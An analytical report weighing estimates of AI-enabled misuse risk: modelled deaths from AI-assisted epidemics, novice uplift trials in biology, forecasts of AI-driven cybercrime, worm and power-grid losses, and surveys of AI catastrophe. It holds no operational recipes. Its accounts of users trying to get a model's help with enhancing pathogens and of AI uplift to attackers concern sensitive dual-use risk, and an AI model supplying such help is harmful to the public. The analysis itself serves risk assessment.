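Willingness and ability also reinforce each other. In Righetti's simulations, raising only the laboratory success of science graduates to 10% keeps deaths below 10,000 a year, and raising only their willingness to one per million keeps them below 33,000. Raising both brings deaths above 100,000 a year. For cyberattacks, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) found that the added risk comes from the numbers of attackers and attempts, the chance of success and the damage per attack, with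 no single key factor.

Another choice matters almost as much as the doubling. Righetti writes that 50% of the novices who could make a virus would also get past the practical obstacles, because anyone who manages the laboratory work is probably unusually capable, but the calculation uses 26%. With 50%, AI would add about 1.8 percentage points.

Evidence from AI companies could eventually narrow the range. Kaelber (2026), in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, describes five cases disclosed by Anthropic in which users hid their countries while asking its model Claude for help making pathogens or toxins more dangerous. Righetti's rates, applied to everyone with the education and money, imply two or three serious attempts a year worldwide, mostly by people who lack the skill. The five cases don't establish a higher number, because they are poor evidence of how many lone attackers want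 to start an epidemic. According to Portside's *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026), by the epidemiologist Katelyn Jetelina, one of the five may have involved a state or military research group, and others concerned toxins, which cannot cause an epidemic.

### The case that attackers are too few

Sceptics point out that biological attacks are very rare although many people have the training. According to Transformer's early 2026 article *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, US universities award nearly 10,000 PhDs in biological and biomedical sciences a year. Yet the deadliest biological attack in modern US history, the anthrax letters of 2001, killed five people. Many forecasters in the 2022 tournament doubted that terrorists would have a motive, and Righetti adds that most terrorists want attention or a political result more than they want to kill as many people as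 possible. Al-Qaeda and ISIS directed their scientists towards weapons that do not spread from person to person.

The modellers reply that few people today have both the skills to make a biological weapon and the desire to use one. *Dark Speculation* (2025), which credits the argument to the writer Holden Karnofsky, describes how AI could change this by giving the skills to people who already have the motive. If so, the good behaviour of biologists is weak evidence of how other people would behave with the same skills.

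Righetti's numbers are also compatible with the absence of known attempts over the past few decades. At 0.3 attempts per million people a year, 150,000 biologists would make one attempt about every 22 years, and most attempts would fail. At a tenth of that rate, they would make one about every 220 years, and a few decades without a known attempt is too short a record to tell the two rates apart. At ten times the rate, they would make one about every two years, which is hard to reconcile with the record unless nearly all attempts stay secret. The record is therefore better evidence against very high estimates than for very low ones. It is also weak evidence of how willing non-biologists are to attempt an attack, and they account for most of the added risk in the model.

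### The case that hands-on skill is the barrier

Another objection is that language models supply information, while an attacker mostly needs laboratory skill, equipment and materials. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) made this argument when models were much weaker. It cited estimates that only about 30,000 people worldwide had the necessary skills and access to materials, about a third of Righetti's figure for people able to carry out an attack. In September 2026, Jetelina still expected physical laboratory work to remain necessary for the foreseeable future.

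Recent experiments give this objection some support. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with language models were about four times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as novices with only the internet. Their scores on the Virology Capabilities Test rose from about 5% to 28%. Active Site's trial found no comparable gain in hands-on laboratory work.

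Righetti's scenario is only just consistent with the trial's results for models from mid-2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) gives a 95% confidence interval for the success rate with language models, from about a quarter of the internet-only rate to 2.6 times that rate. The top of the interval would be a gain of about 11 percentage points, just above the 10 that Righetti assumes. Novices with language models did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks, and among those who stayed to the end, significantly more succeeded at growing cells (80% compared with 63%).

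The eight-week trial tests the scenario better than its length suggests, even though a determined attacker might work for a year. Righetti estimates that only about 8% of people who put in a month of effort would continue for a whole year, and the survey he uses implies that most successes by unaided science graduates would come from this minority. For AI to make many more people successful, it would have to help those who would otherwise give up within three to six months.

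In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (October 2026), SecureBio scientists Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak reject the premise that hands-on skill is a strong barrier. They distinguish basic laboratory techniques, which people can learn in days or weeks, from the expert judgement needed to diagnose unfamiliar problems, which takes years to develop. They argue that the simplest forms of misuse need only the basic techniques, and that hundreds of thousands of people already do laboratory work as part of their jobs or education.

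If they are right, Righetti's baseline may be too low, since many people could learn the techniques without AI. AI would not necessarily add more risk, though, because an attacker who needs only basic techniques has less use for it than one who needs expert judgement, who could gain much more. The low success rate in the trial, even with the materials supplied, suggests that combining the techniques is harder than learning each one. But models have improved greatly since mid-2025, so repeating the trial with current ones would provide much better evidence than further argument about the old result.

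### The case that test scores say little about attacks

A 2024 review by Peppin and colleagues found four studies of whether language models helped people plan biological attacks. One had no comparison group with internet access. The two largest, with 45 and 100 participants, found no statistically significant benefit. Anthropic reported a minor benefit, but without enough detail to judge its significance. Peppin and colleagues concluded that the models available then posed no immediate risk, and that researchers should study the whole process from intention to attack.

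The models they reviewed are long out of date, but it is still unclear how test results relate to real attacks. Anthropic, in a passage about a model released in early 2026 quoted by Transformer, was "not sure how uplift measured on an evaluation translates into real world uplift". Steph Batalis, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Transformer that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in history, which makes it hard to know whether lack of knowledge is what stops people.

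Righetti's model partly meets the request for whole-chain analysis. Its AI scenario starts from the result of a laboratory trial rather than a score on a written test, and uses that result to change one factor in the calculation. Readers can criticize the remaining steps one at a time and substitute their own values in a web calculator. But the model does not supply the missing evidence. Righetti says the factors with the weakest support are the share of people who would try and the chance that a known virus would cause an epidemic. For the latter, he relies partly on private conversations with experts and withholds some of the detail for security reasons.

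Weak evidence justifies a wider range of estimates, and widening a log-normal range around the same median raises the mean, so weak evidence is not a reason to treat the risk as small. A sceptic needs a reason to lower the median, such as evidence that few people would attempt an attack or that AI does not help novices.

Most of the biosecurity experts Transformer interviewed worried more about skilled attackers than about novices, and company tests at the time suggested that models sped up experts' research but often confused novices. If AI doubles the success rate of biologists with PhDs, as Righetti assumes, but has no effect on anyone else, the added yearly risk in the model falls from about 1 percentage point to 0.12. At 2.5 million deaths per epidemic, the expected additional deaths fall from about 24,000 a year to 3,000. If biologists are also only a tenth as likely to attempt an attack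 as Righetti assumes, the figure falls to 300.

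## Estimates of AI-enabled cyber losses and cyber catastrophe

Researchers have decades of records of cyberattacks, but they nearly always measure the harm in dollars. "Cyber risk" also covers very different outcomes: steady losses from fraud and extortion, a single event that costs $100 billion or more, and deaths when an attack disables a hospital, a power grid or a water supply. Each outcome needs its own estimate because one can change without the others. For example, fraud losses could double without anyone dying.

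### Ordinary cybercrime

Victims of cyber-enabled crime reported nearly $21 billion in losses to the FBI in 2025, about twice as much as in 2022. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts how this total would grow under two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant to human workers in 2030. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The table gives the median forecasts.

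| Losses reported to the FBI | 2026 | 2028 | 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow AI progress | $25 billion | $35 billion | $46 billion |
| Rapid AI progress | $31 billion | $50 billion | $70 billion |

In the rapid scenario, the experts also saw a one-in-four chance that losses would reach $93 billion or more by 2031.

About half of the rise from $21 billion to $70 billion would happen under slow progress too. For a decision about the pace of AI, the relevant figure is the $24 billion gap between the scenarios in 2031. That gap understates AI's total contribution, because criminals use AI in the slow scenario as well. The FBI's count of AI's contribution is much smaller. According to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*, the bureau linked $893 million of the 2025 losses to AI, about 4% of the total. The bureau thinks this may be an underestimate, and victims often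 can't tell whether AI wrote a scammer's messages. Many of the institute's forecasters expected deception to drive future losses, through deepfakes and messages tailored to each victim.

The FBI's total also leaves out crimes that nobody reports to it, including most of those outside the United States. GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* puts worldwide damage at about $500 billion a year, with a 90% range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Of this, individuals lose about $200 billion directly, businesses lose or spend another $200 billion because of attacks, and the remaining $100 billion is spending on defence. The estimate scales up British and American surveys of victims, so it doesn't rely on police reports, but it assumes that other countries have similar losses relative to the size of their economies.

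If rapid progress raised worldwide damage by the same 52% over slow progress, the difference would be about $260 billion a year even at today's scale. This figure is rough, because spending on defence need not grow at the same rate as losses, but it is ten times the gap in the FBI's numbers. GovAI also warns that the data are too patchy to show a modest AI-driven increase directly. A 20% rise would add $100 billion a year, and researchers might not detect it in the statistics.

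Some of this money only changes hands. When a scammer steals $1,000, the scammer gains what the victim loses, and economists often treat such transfers differently from destroyed wealth. The harm to society comes from spending on prevention and recovery, work interrupted by attacks, and victims' distress. A cost–benefit analysis would be biased against AI if it counted every stolen dollar as a loss but only newly created income as a benefit.

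### From test scores to yearly losses

Each expert on the panel gave only a total. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, published in December 2025 by a team led by the organisation SaferAI, instead estimates yearly losses by combining estimates of their parts, as Righetti did for epidemics. Its nine models cover attacks ranging from an amateur redirecting company payments to a state stealing defence secrets.

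To estimate an attack's chance of success, the team divided the attack into stages, using a standard catalogue of attackers' tactics that runs from scouting a target to doing the damage. An attack fails if any necessary stage fails. If an attacker has a 50% chance at the first stage and, having passed it, a 40% chance at the second, the chance of passing both is 20%. The team then multiplied the overall chance by the number of attackers, the number of yearly attempts and the damage per successful attack.

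One model covers ransomware attacks on small companies, in which criminals lock the victim's files, steal copies and demand payment. The team assumed that, without AI, ten criminal groups would each make 200 attempts a year and succeed 6.4% of the time, which gives 128 successful attacks. Each would cause roughly $0.8 million in damage, most of it the cost of recovery, for a yearly total of about $102 million.

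To add AI, the team had to link test scores to these numbers, because scores alone leave out how attackers behave and whom they target, as *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* points out. The team chose two tests, one of security puzzles and the other of real software flaws, and ranked the tasks in each by difficulty. Nine cybersecurity experts then imagined that attackers had unrestricted use of an AI that could solve every task up to a given level of difficulty. For each level, they estimated the attackers' chance of success at a stage, the number of attackers, or the damage. They gave a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and their confidence in that range, then discussed their answers and revised them.

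Each expert had to make 50 such estimates for this one model. For the other eight models, the team therefore instructed an AI, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five different experts, and a human expert checked the answers for implausible values. The team also ran the simulated experts on the ransomware model, which allows a comparison with the human experts. The table uses the simulated experts' most likely value for each factor, multiplied in the same way as the baseline.

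| Ransomware against small companies | No AI | Best AI of late 2025 | AI that solves every task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Chance of success | 6.4% | 11% | 14% |
| Damage per success | $0.8 million | $0.9 million | $0.95 million |
| Yearly damage | $102 million | about $260 million | about $590 million |

None of the factors triples, but their product rises nearly sixfold. The team's simulation, which draws from the whole range of answers, gives a 90% range of $9 million to $1.7 billion a year for the AI of late 2025, and $30 million to $2.9 billion a year for AI that solves every task. AI models have become much better at attacking software since late 2025, so the last column is probably the better guide to late 2026.

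The human experts expected much larger increases in total damage than the stand-ins did, sometimes more than ten times as large. The two groups agreed closely on the chance of success at each stage, with an average difference of under 6%, but the stand-ins' estimates of the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage were up to 70% lower. If the humans are right, the other eight models probably understate the risk. But no data link these test scores to real attacks, so the comparison can't show which group is more accurate.

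The AI of late 2025 raised expected damage in seven of the nine models. It lowered expected damage in the other two, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, apparently because the stand-ins thought AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. The stand-ins also gave narrower ranges than the baseline, with fewer very high values, which lowers the mean even if the most likely value stays the same. Some of the apparent fall may therefore come from how the stand-ins expressed uncertainty.

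The method handles rare, extreme attacks poorly. The team thinks damage per attack is probably "fat-tailed", meaning that rare catastrophes make up a substantial part of the average. Experts struggle to allow for these events when they estimate an average and a range around it. The team recommends modelling them separately, and suggests that decision-makers might prefer to know the probability that losses exceed a given amount.

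The models also assume that defences stay constant as AI improves and that attackers can get round every safeguard. Both assumptions raise the estimates. In practice, companies spend more on security when they lose more money to attackers. The team advises against basing decisions on its exact numbers, and the nine scenarios do not add up to a worldwide total. The models are more useful for showing where an estimate comes from than for supplying a figure for an expected-value calculation.

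### A single event costing $100 billion

A computer worm, a program that spreads from machine to machine by itself, could cause enormous losses in a single attack. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026) estimate that two worms released in 2017, WannaCry and NotPetya, caused about $1 billion and $10 billion in damage, respectively. They may be the costliest cyberattacks ever. WannaCry contained an accidental off switch that halted it after seven hours, and NotPetya's makers had tried to limit the damage to Ukraine. Halstead and Righetti think worst-case versions could have cost around $100 billion.

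Such worms need unusually powerful exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw), which few people can develop. Both 2017 worms used exploits that the US National Security Agency had developed and a hacking group had leaked a few weeks earlier. Once other attackers had these exploits, two major attacks followed within two months, which suggests that developing them was the main obstacle.

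Halstead and Righetti then considered a scenario in which AI removes much of that obstacle, so that a quarter of moderately skilled hackers could develop such an exploit in three months. Expected damage rises by roughly $1–10 billion in their model, which counts only the first major worm of the year. They also surveyed around 20 experts and superforecasters, whose estimates could include every attack. Under the same scenario, the median respondent's probability of a worm costing $10 billion or more in 2026 roughly tripled, and total expected damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars a year.

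These figures assume that developers release the AI openly without safeguards. The median expert and the median superforecaster thought that restricting access to the models, or giving defenders a four-month head start, would reduce the risk, though respondents disagreed about how much. Like the reviewers of Righetti's epidemic model, the respondents had read a draft of the analysis before answering. The survey began in 2025, before Anthropic developed Claude Mythos, a model far better at making exploits than its predecessors. The median expert had expected AI to reach the level the survey asked about in 2031, and the median superforecaster in 2029. Halstead and Righetti now think both dates look too late.

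An attack on a power grid could be even more expensive. *Business Blackout* (2015), a report by the University of Cambridge and the insurance market Lloyd's of London, describes a scenario in which hackers cut off power to 93 million people in 15 US states and Washington, D.C. Insurance Journal puts the loss at up to $1 trillion and says insurers could pay more than $70 billion. According to Fortune (2015), Lloyd's estimated that such an attack would happen once in 200 years. Taken literally, that makes the expected loss at most $5 billion a year, near the middle of Halstead and Righetti's range for worms.

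GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* (July 2026) estimates that a $100 billion loss would require a blackout affecting about 100 million people for a week. Such a blackout would be about 10,000 times as disruptive as any cyberattack on a grid so far. The Lloyd's scenario has a maximum loss ten times as large but affects slightly fewer people, so it presumably involves a longer outage or more knock-on losses.

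Unlike the worm case, where a single skill is the main obstacle, an attack on the grid would require coordinating many kinds of expertise against dozens or hundreds of targets at once. Some states may already be able to do this, but they have reason to fear retaliation, so better AI might not change the risk much. An AI that let less skilled groups do the same would probably become more dangerous in other ways first. GovAI therefore considers the $100 billion scenario a poor trigger for costly safeguards, and finds attacks that cause $10 billion in losses considerably easier to imagine.

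### Deaths, and whether cyber harm belongs in the sum

A blackout can kill people by stopping medical equipment, traffic signals and water pumps. The Lloyd's scenario includes a rise in deaths as health and safety systems fail, but recorded attacks on infrastructure have been far smaller. In *US grid grows more vulnerable to cyberattacks* (McDonnell, 2026), a senior US energy official said the threat was intensifying, although the country had so far avoided a large-scale breach of its grid. *A Cyberattack That Will Live in Infamy*, an openly partisan article in the Washington Free Beacon, reports that later in 2026 Iranian hackers shut down a British power plant for several days. It calls this the most successful known attack of its kind but says it did little damage.

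If the Lloyd's blackout doubled the death rate among 93 million people for a week, it would kill about 16,000 more people, since about 0.9% of Americans die each year. At a probability of one in 200 a year, that is 80 expected deaths a year. If AI made the attack ten times as likely, the figure would be 800, still far below the 12,000 a year from AI-enabled epidemics in Righetti's headline estimate.

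For the blackout to match those 12,000 deaths at the original probability, it would have to kill 2.4 million people, or one in 39 of those affected. That might happen if the outage lasted for months and people ran out of clean water, food and medicine. But attackers would have to stop engineers from restoring power for that long, and even a week-long outage would far exceed any that a cyberattack is known to have caused. A cyberattack could also kill far more people by starting a war, but an estimate of that risk depends mostly on how governments would respond.

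Cyber harm therefore enters the overall comparison mainly as financial loss, so its importance depends on the dollar value placed on a death. The $24 billion gap in reported cybercrime equals about 1,700 deaths at the US health department's value of $14.1 million each, or 10,900 at the Forecasting Research Institute's $2.2 million. Even at the higher value, the $260 billion worldwide gap equals about 18,000 deaths, more than Righetti's 12,000. On these numbers, losses from ordinary cybercrime are larger than those from either the worms or the blackout, although much of the money is transferred from victims to criminals rather than destroyed.

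Listing these losses under "mass casualties" would be misleading, because readers might infer from $100 billion in fraud that thousands of people will die. Adding deaths to a published dollar loss can also double-count them, because some totals, including Lloyd's, already account for higher mortality.

### What happened in 2026

All these estimates assume that more capable AI leads to more harm. In 2026 AI became very good at finding software flaws, which partly tests this assumption. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the number of flaws recorded that year had passed 100,000 by mid-November, more than double the 2025 total. The security firm VulnCheck found that the share of flaws exploited by attackers stayed near 1.4%.

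If attackers exploit a constant share of flaws and the number of flaws doubles, they exploit twice as many. At 1.4%, they would exploit fewer than 700 flaws out of fewer than 50,000, and 1,400 out of 100,000.

Other counts differ on whether this happened. Cisco's research unit Talos found that published flaws rose 105% over a year, while additions to the US government's list of exploited flaws rose only 37% (reported in Hinton, 2026, *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*). The exploited share would then have fallen by about a third. Microsoft issued notices for 1,415 flaws in October, compared with about 100 a month before June, and attackers had exploited only one of the 1,415 by the time of release. Google's researchers instead conclude that AI is measurably changing the pace of exploitation as well as discovery (*Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends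 in the AI Era*, 2026). *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that Google found exploitation had grown by almost 100%.

The US list includes only flaws that the government has confirmed were used in attacks, so it may omit some of the flaws Google sees or add them later. Neither count measures the damage from the attacks. One exploited flaw in widely used software can cost more than hundreds in obscure programs, so the number of exploited flaws can't be used to test the estimates for worms.

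In October, flaws in PHP, a programming language behind much of the web, came closer to such a test. Many people feared a wave of break-ins before website owners could install the fixes. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempts to exploit the flaws to 17 October, four days before the fixes, and says mass activity began shortly after their release. *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts by 22 October, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of none that had succeeded. Germany's cybersecurity agency had found the flaws harder to use than expected.

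Some attacks succeeded later. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* describes the situation in late October. On 28 October, Corvin (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* that attackers had compromised 24 firewalls and broken into a network linked to the US government. This was serious espionage, but it did far less damage than NotPetya. In December, Irei (2026) was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had faced a real emergency or overreacted.

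Defenders may deserve much of the credit. They had fixes ready, and some organisations, including Japanese banks, took systems offline to protect them. Counts of successful attacks leave out the losses from these shutdowns. A VulnCheck researcher said in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) that AI was so far helping people find flaws more than exploit them. Talos expects the surge in newly found flaws to level off once AI has worked through old code. If owners install the fixes, attackers using the same models will have fewer flaws left to find.

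But the defenders may have been lucky. *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that a small team of maintainers had known about the bug for two years. An attacker with a capable model could have found it during that time, and a flaw that was easier to exploit could have caused far more damage in the four days before the fixes. It may also be too early to see the effect, because criminals need time to adopt new tools and developers have restricted some of the most capable models. As similar models become available without safeguards, the record of 2026 will become a less useful guide to the future.

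We can learn very little about rare disasters from a single year. Suppose AI has tripled the yearly chance of a computer worm that causes $10 billion in losses, from 5% to 15%. The chance of a year without one would fall only from 95% to 85%. Someone who had thought it equally likely that the risk had tripled or stayed the same should, after a year without such a worm, lower the chance that it had tripled only from 50% to 47%.

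## Forecasts of wider AI catastrophe and how far to trust them

Forecasters have also estimated risks of AI catastrophe much broader than epidemics and cyberattacks, and people often quote these estimates in arguments about misuse. The main estimates published in 2026 for the years to 2030 vary from 0.08% to more than 20%, largely because the forecasters were answering different questions.

The lowest figures come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute (2025) launched with 339 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and AI policy. The institute surveys them about once a month. In Wave 9, in May and June 2026, it asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. The experts answered for the slow and rapid scenarios used in the cybercrime forecasts. AIRO,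 the institute's dashboard of forecasts by AI models, covers a similar question. Its figures from 10 September 2026 are medians for four models: GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 Pro, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.

The highest figures come from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a Delphi study by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland. Between September and November 2025, 272 experts assessed 24 risks, including fraud, misinformation and environmental harm. They answered anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and revised their own over several rounds. For each risk they knew about, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm that might occur by 2030. Assuming no extra measures against AI risks, they gave the top level, "catastrophic", an average of at least 10 points for 18 of the 24 risks. Assuming cost-effective measures, the average for that level stayed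 above 10 for five risks.

| Forecast | What counts as a catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, slow progress | AI kills over 10% of humanity | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| LEAP experts, rapid progress | The same | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| LEAP experts, no scenario given | The same | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| AIRO's four AI models | Nearly the same | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |
| Delphi experts, weapons and cyberattacks | Over 1 million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable harm | 21% | – | – |

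The Delphi study gives a 95% confidence interval of 15% to 27.5% for the 21% average. The interval measures how much the average might move with a different sample of similar experts, but not how far such experts might be wrong as a group.

### A tenth of humanity or $100 billion

A tenth of humanity is about 800 million people, so the LEAP and AIRO threshold is 800 times the Delphi study's million deaths. An outcome can also meet the Delphi threshold without any deaths. MIT FutureTech's severity scale for the study lists ten kinds of harm, and experts were instructed to use the highest level that any of them would reach. The catastrophic level includes a global loss of privacy and a global breakdown of truth and trust.

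Financial losses of $100 billion are not very unusual. The researchers first set the threshold at $10 billion, then raised it because some of the risks already cost more than that each year. A 20% rise in cybercrime would reach the new threshold within a year, based on GovAI's estimate of worldwide damage.

The scale also counts losses without subtracting anyone's gains. PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030* quotes a comment that if 200 graphic designers on $50,000 a year lose their jobs to AI for one year, the damage exceeds $1 million, even if the rest of society benefits. By that measure, two million such workers losing a year's pay would be a $100 billion catastrophe. That might be a serious social problem, but a cost–benefit analysis would also have to count what employers and customers gained.

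Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) nevertheless put the chance at one in five and described harm "that could kill millions". The experts never forecast deaths, though a reader would reasonably think they had.

The 24 risks also can't be combined into one overall probability, because the categories overlap. An AI that helps someone make a biological weapon, for example, belongs under both "weapons and cyberattacks" and "dangerous capabilities". MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) warns readers not to combine the figures for this reason. If 18 of the risks each had an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, the chance of at least one would be 85%, but overlapping risks aren't independent.

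Definitions probably don't explain the whole gap, because LEAP's forecasts imply a lower probability even for a much smaller disaster, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave this a 62% chance by 2050 and, if it happens at all, a one-in-four chance of happening by 2031. Multiplying the two gives about 16% by 2031. The Delphi experts gave a 21% chance by 2030 to disasters from weapons and cyberattacks alone, even though their death threshold was 20,000 times as high.

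Some of this difference may still come from the wording. LEAP asked about a single event, while the Delphi question lets harm build up over five years and includes harms that can't be measured in deaths or dollars. The two panels also differ. The Delphi experts specialise in AI risk, some of them volunteered through a public form, and each rated only the risks in their own field, which may be the ones that worry them most. The study acknowledges that they may be less well calibrated than practised forecasters.

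### How much of the total is misuse

All these totals combine misuse with war, accidents and loss of control, and none includes a separate figure for misuse. The Delphi category of weapons and cyberattacks comes closest because it covers only cases where a person uses AI as a weapon, but it combines lone attackers with governments that build autonomous weapons.

The term "AI-related" can also be read broadly. In the rapid scenario, the median LEAP expert attributes to AI about two-thirds of the total risk of losing a tenth of humanity this century, compared with roughly 30% in the slow scenario. Experts who gave AI a large share argued that it is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. On that view, a nuclear war in which both sides used AI might count as AI-related. Other experts treated the non-AI routes as substantial risks of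 their own.

Forecasts of AI catastrophe can change a great deal depending on whether they count wars. Samotsvety (2024), a group of experienced forecasters, published estimates of disasters that might precede an existential catastrophe. One commenter gives superintelligent AI a 40% chance of arriving within ten years, and puts the chance of a million deaths from AI at 70% if it arrives and 20% if it doesn't, which makes the overall chance of a million deaths 40%. This commenter counts wars fought with AI, while another is unsure whether they belong in the AI total.

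The share of catastrophe risk due to misuse affects expected deaths from misuse more than almost anything else in these surveys. In LEAP's rapid scenario, the risk of a catastrophe by 2050 is 4 percentage points higher than in its slow one. With at least 800 million deaths per catastrophe, that adds at least 32 million expected deaths, or about 1.3 million a year. Righetti's headline figure for AI-enabled epidemics is 12,000 a year. The two estimates roughly agree if misuse accounts for a hundredth of LEAP's added risk, but LEAP's is more than 50 times as high if misuse accounts for half.

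LEAP provides only weak evidence about the right share. For the smaller disaster, forecasters most often expected AI errors in critical infrastructure and cyberattacks, followed by military systems. Deliberate use of AI as a weapon ranked lower, alongside transport accidents. This ranking probably does not apply to the larger catastrophe, because few infrastructure failures could kill 800 million people, while a pandemic conceivably could.

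The 4-point difference also doesn't measure how much deciding to slow AI down would reduce the risk. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) gives the example of an election. A bad economy may bring a party to power and then continue, so a forecast that the economy will be weak if the party wins does not show that the party would weaken it. Similarly, rapid AI progress may be more likely when countries are racing each other and neglecting safety, conditions that would raise the risk at any speed. LEAP's forecasters did give a causal reason for the difference, that faster progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt. But the survey cannot show how much of the 4 points a deliberate slowdown would remove.

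### Little feedback on rare events

People learn to forecast by finding out when they were wrong. Suppose one forecaster gives each of 300 unrelated events a 1% chance and another gives each a 0.1% chance. The first expects three to happen and the second expects fewer than one, so the results would be some evidence of who is better calibrated. Nobody can run this test on the death of a tenth of humanity, and a decade without such a catastrophe is almost equally compatible with a 1% forecast and a 0.1% forecast.

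Researchers can instead check whether the same people do well on easier questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores forecasts from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) on the 38 of its 172 questions that now have answers. Superforecasters and domain experts were almost equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend.

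The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen. This makes it hard to judge forecasts of catastrophe by track record, since a rule that always predicts no catastrophe will score very well until one happens.

The institute also found correlations close to zero between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-run risks. Short-run accuracy therefore cannot settle the dispute between superforecasters and experts, whose median estimates of the chance of extinction from pathogens differed by a factor of more than 80.

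The groups sometimes give similar forecasts. In LEAP, the median superforecaster gave the smaller AI disaster a 70% chance by 2050, slightly more than the median expert's 62%. They tend to diverge over extreme outcomes, which neither group has any practice forecasting. One can argue that experts choose their field because the danger already worries them, or that superforecasters rely too heavily on the past when something new is happening. Both are probably partly true, but the XPT results so far give no reason to prefer either group's estimate of catastrophic risk.

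### Forecasters keep underestimating AI

The XPT did find a difference between superforecasters and experts on AI progress. Across four measures, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the results that AI actually achieved, and experts 24.6%. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Participants underestimated AI progress but were too optimistic about cheap green hydrogen and machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air.

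Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, finds the same pattern over the following 18 months. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, experts also underestimated it, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd, a member of the LEAP panel, had forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026. That was higher than most forecasts, but AI reached 94% by September. In December 2024, the median forecast among more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would first solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, a famous list in mathematics, in about 2054. OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of them in September 2026.

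Some forecasts of AI progress have been accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecasts for several tests were close, including 40% for FrontierMath against an actual 40.7%. The clear exception was Cybench, a test of cybersecurity skills, which matter more for misuse than mathematical skills do. Forecasts for that test were 20 percentage points too low.

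LEAP's scenarios allow a rough correction for this bias. The panel's 2% forecast for 2050 equals the weighted average of its forecasts for rapid and slow progress if rapid progress has a one-in-four chance and slow progress three in four. If the two are equally likely, the average is 3%, and if rapid progress has a three-in-four chance, it is 4%. These calculations mix medians from different people and leave out anything between the two scenarios, but they suggest that underestimating the pace of AI would make the overall forecast too low by a factor of about two, not ten.

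Larger corrections would need an argument that the 1% and 5% forecasts are too low. Showing that forecasters misjudged AI's abilities is not enough to establish this, because a catastrophe also depends on attackers, defences and governments. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. They have therefore predicted some of AI's effects better than its test scores, although slow economic change may be a poor guide to sudden disasters.

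### Averages, and forecasters that make the same mistakes

How researchers combine answers can change the result as much as whom they ask. One comment in the Samotsvety forecasts describes an estimate that swings between 0.2% and 20%, and suggests taking the geometric mean. That gives 2%, while the ordinary mean of the same two figures is 10.1%, about five times as high.

The Delphi study reports means and LEAP reports medians, which may explain some of the gap between their forecasts. If four-fifths of a panel put a risk at 6% and the rest put it at 80%, the median would be 6% and the mean about 21%. The Delphi experts disagreed sharply about the likelihood of catastrophic outcomes, so a minority with high estimates could be raising the means.

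The XPT's median forecasts were considerably more accurate than those of the typical individual forecaster. This supports using medians on ordinary questions, but it provides little evidence for using them on one-in-a-thousand risks, where a few people with high estimates may have noticed something real. Using a median to calculate expected value also has the same problem here as in the pandemic surveys.

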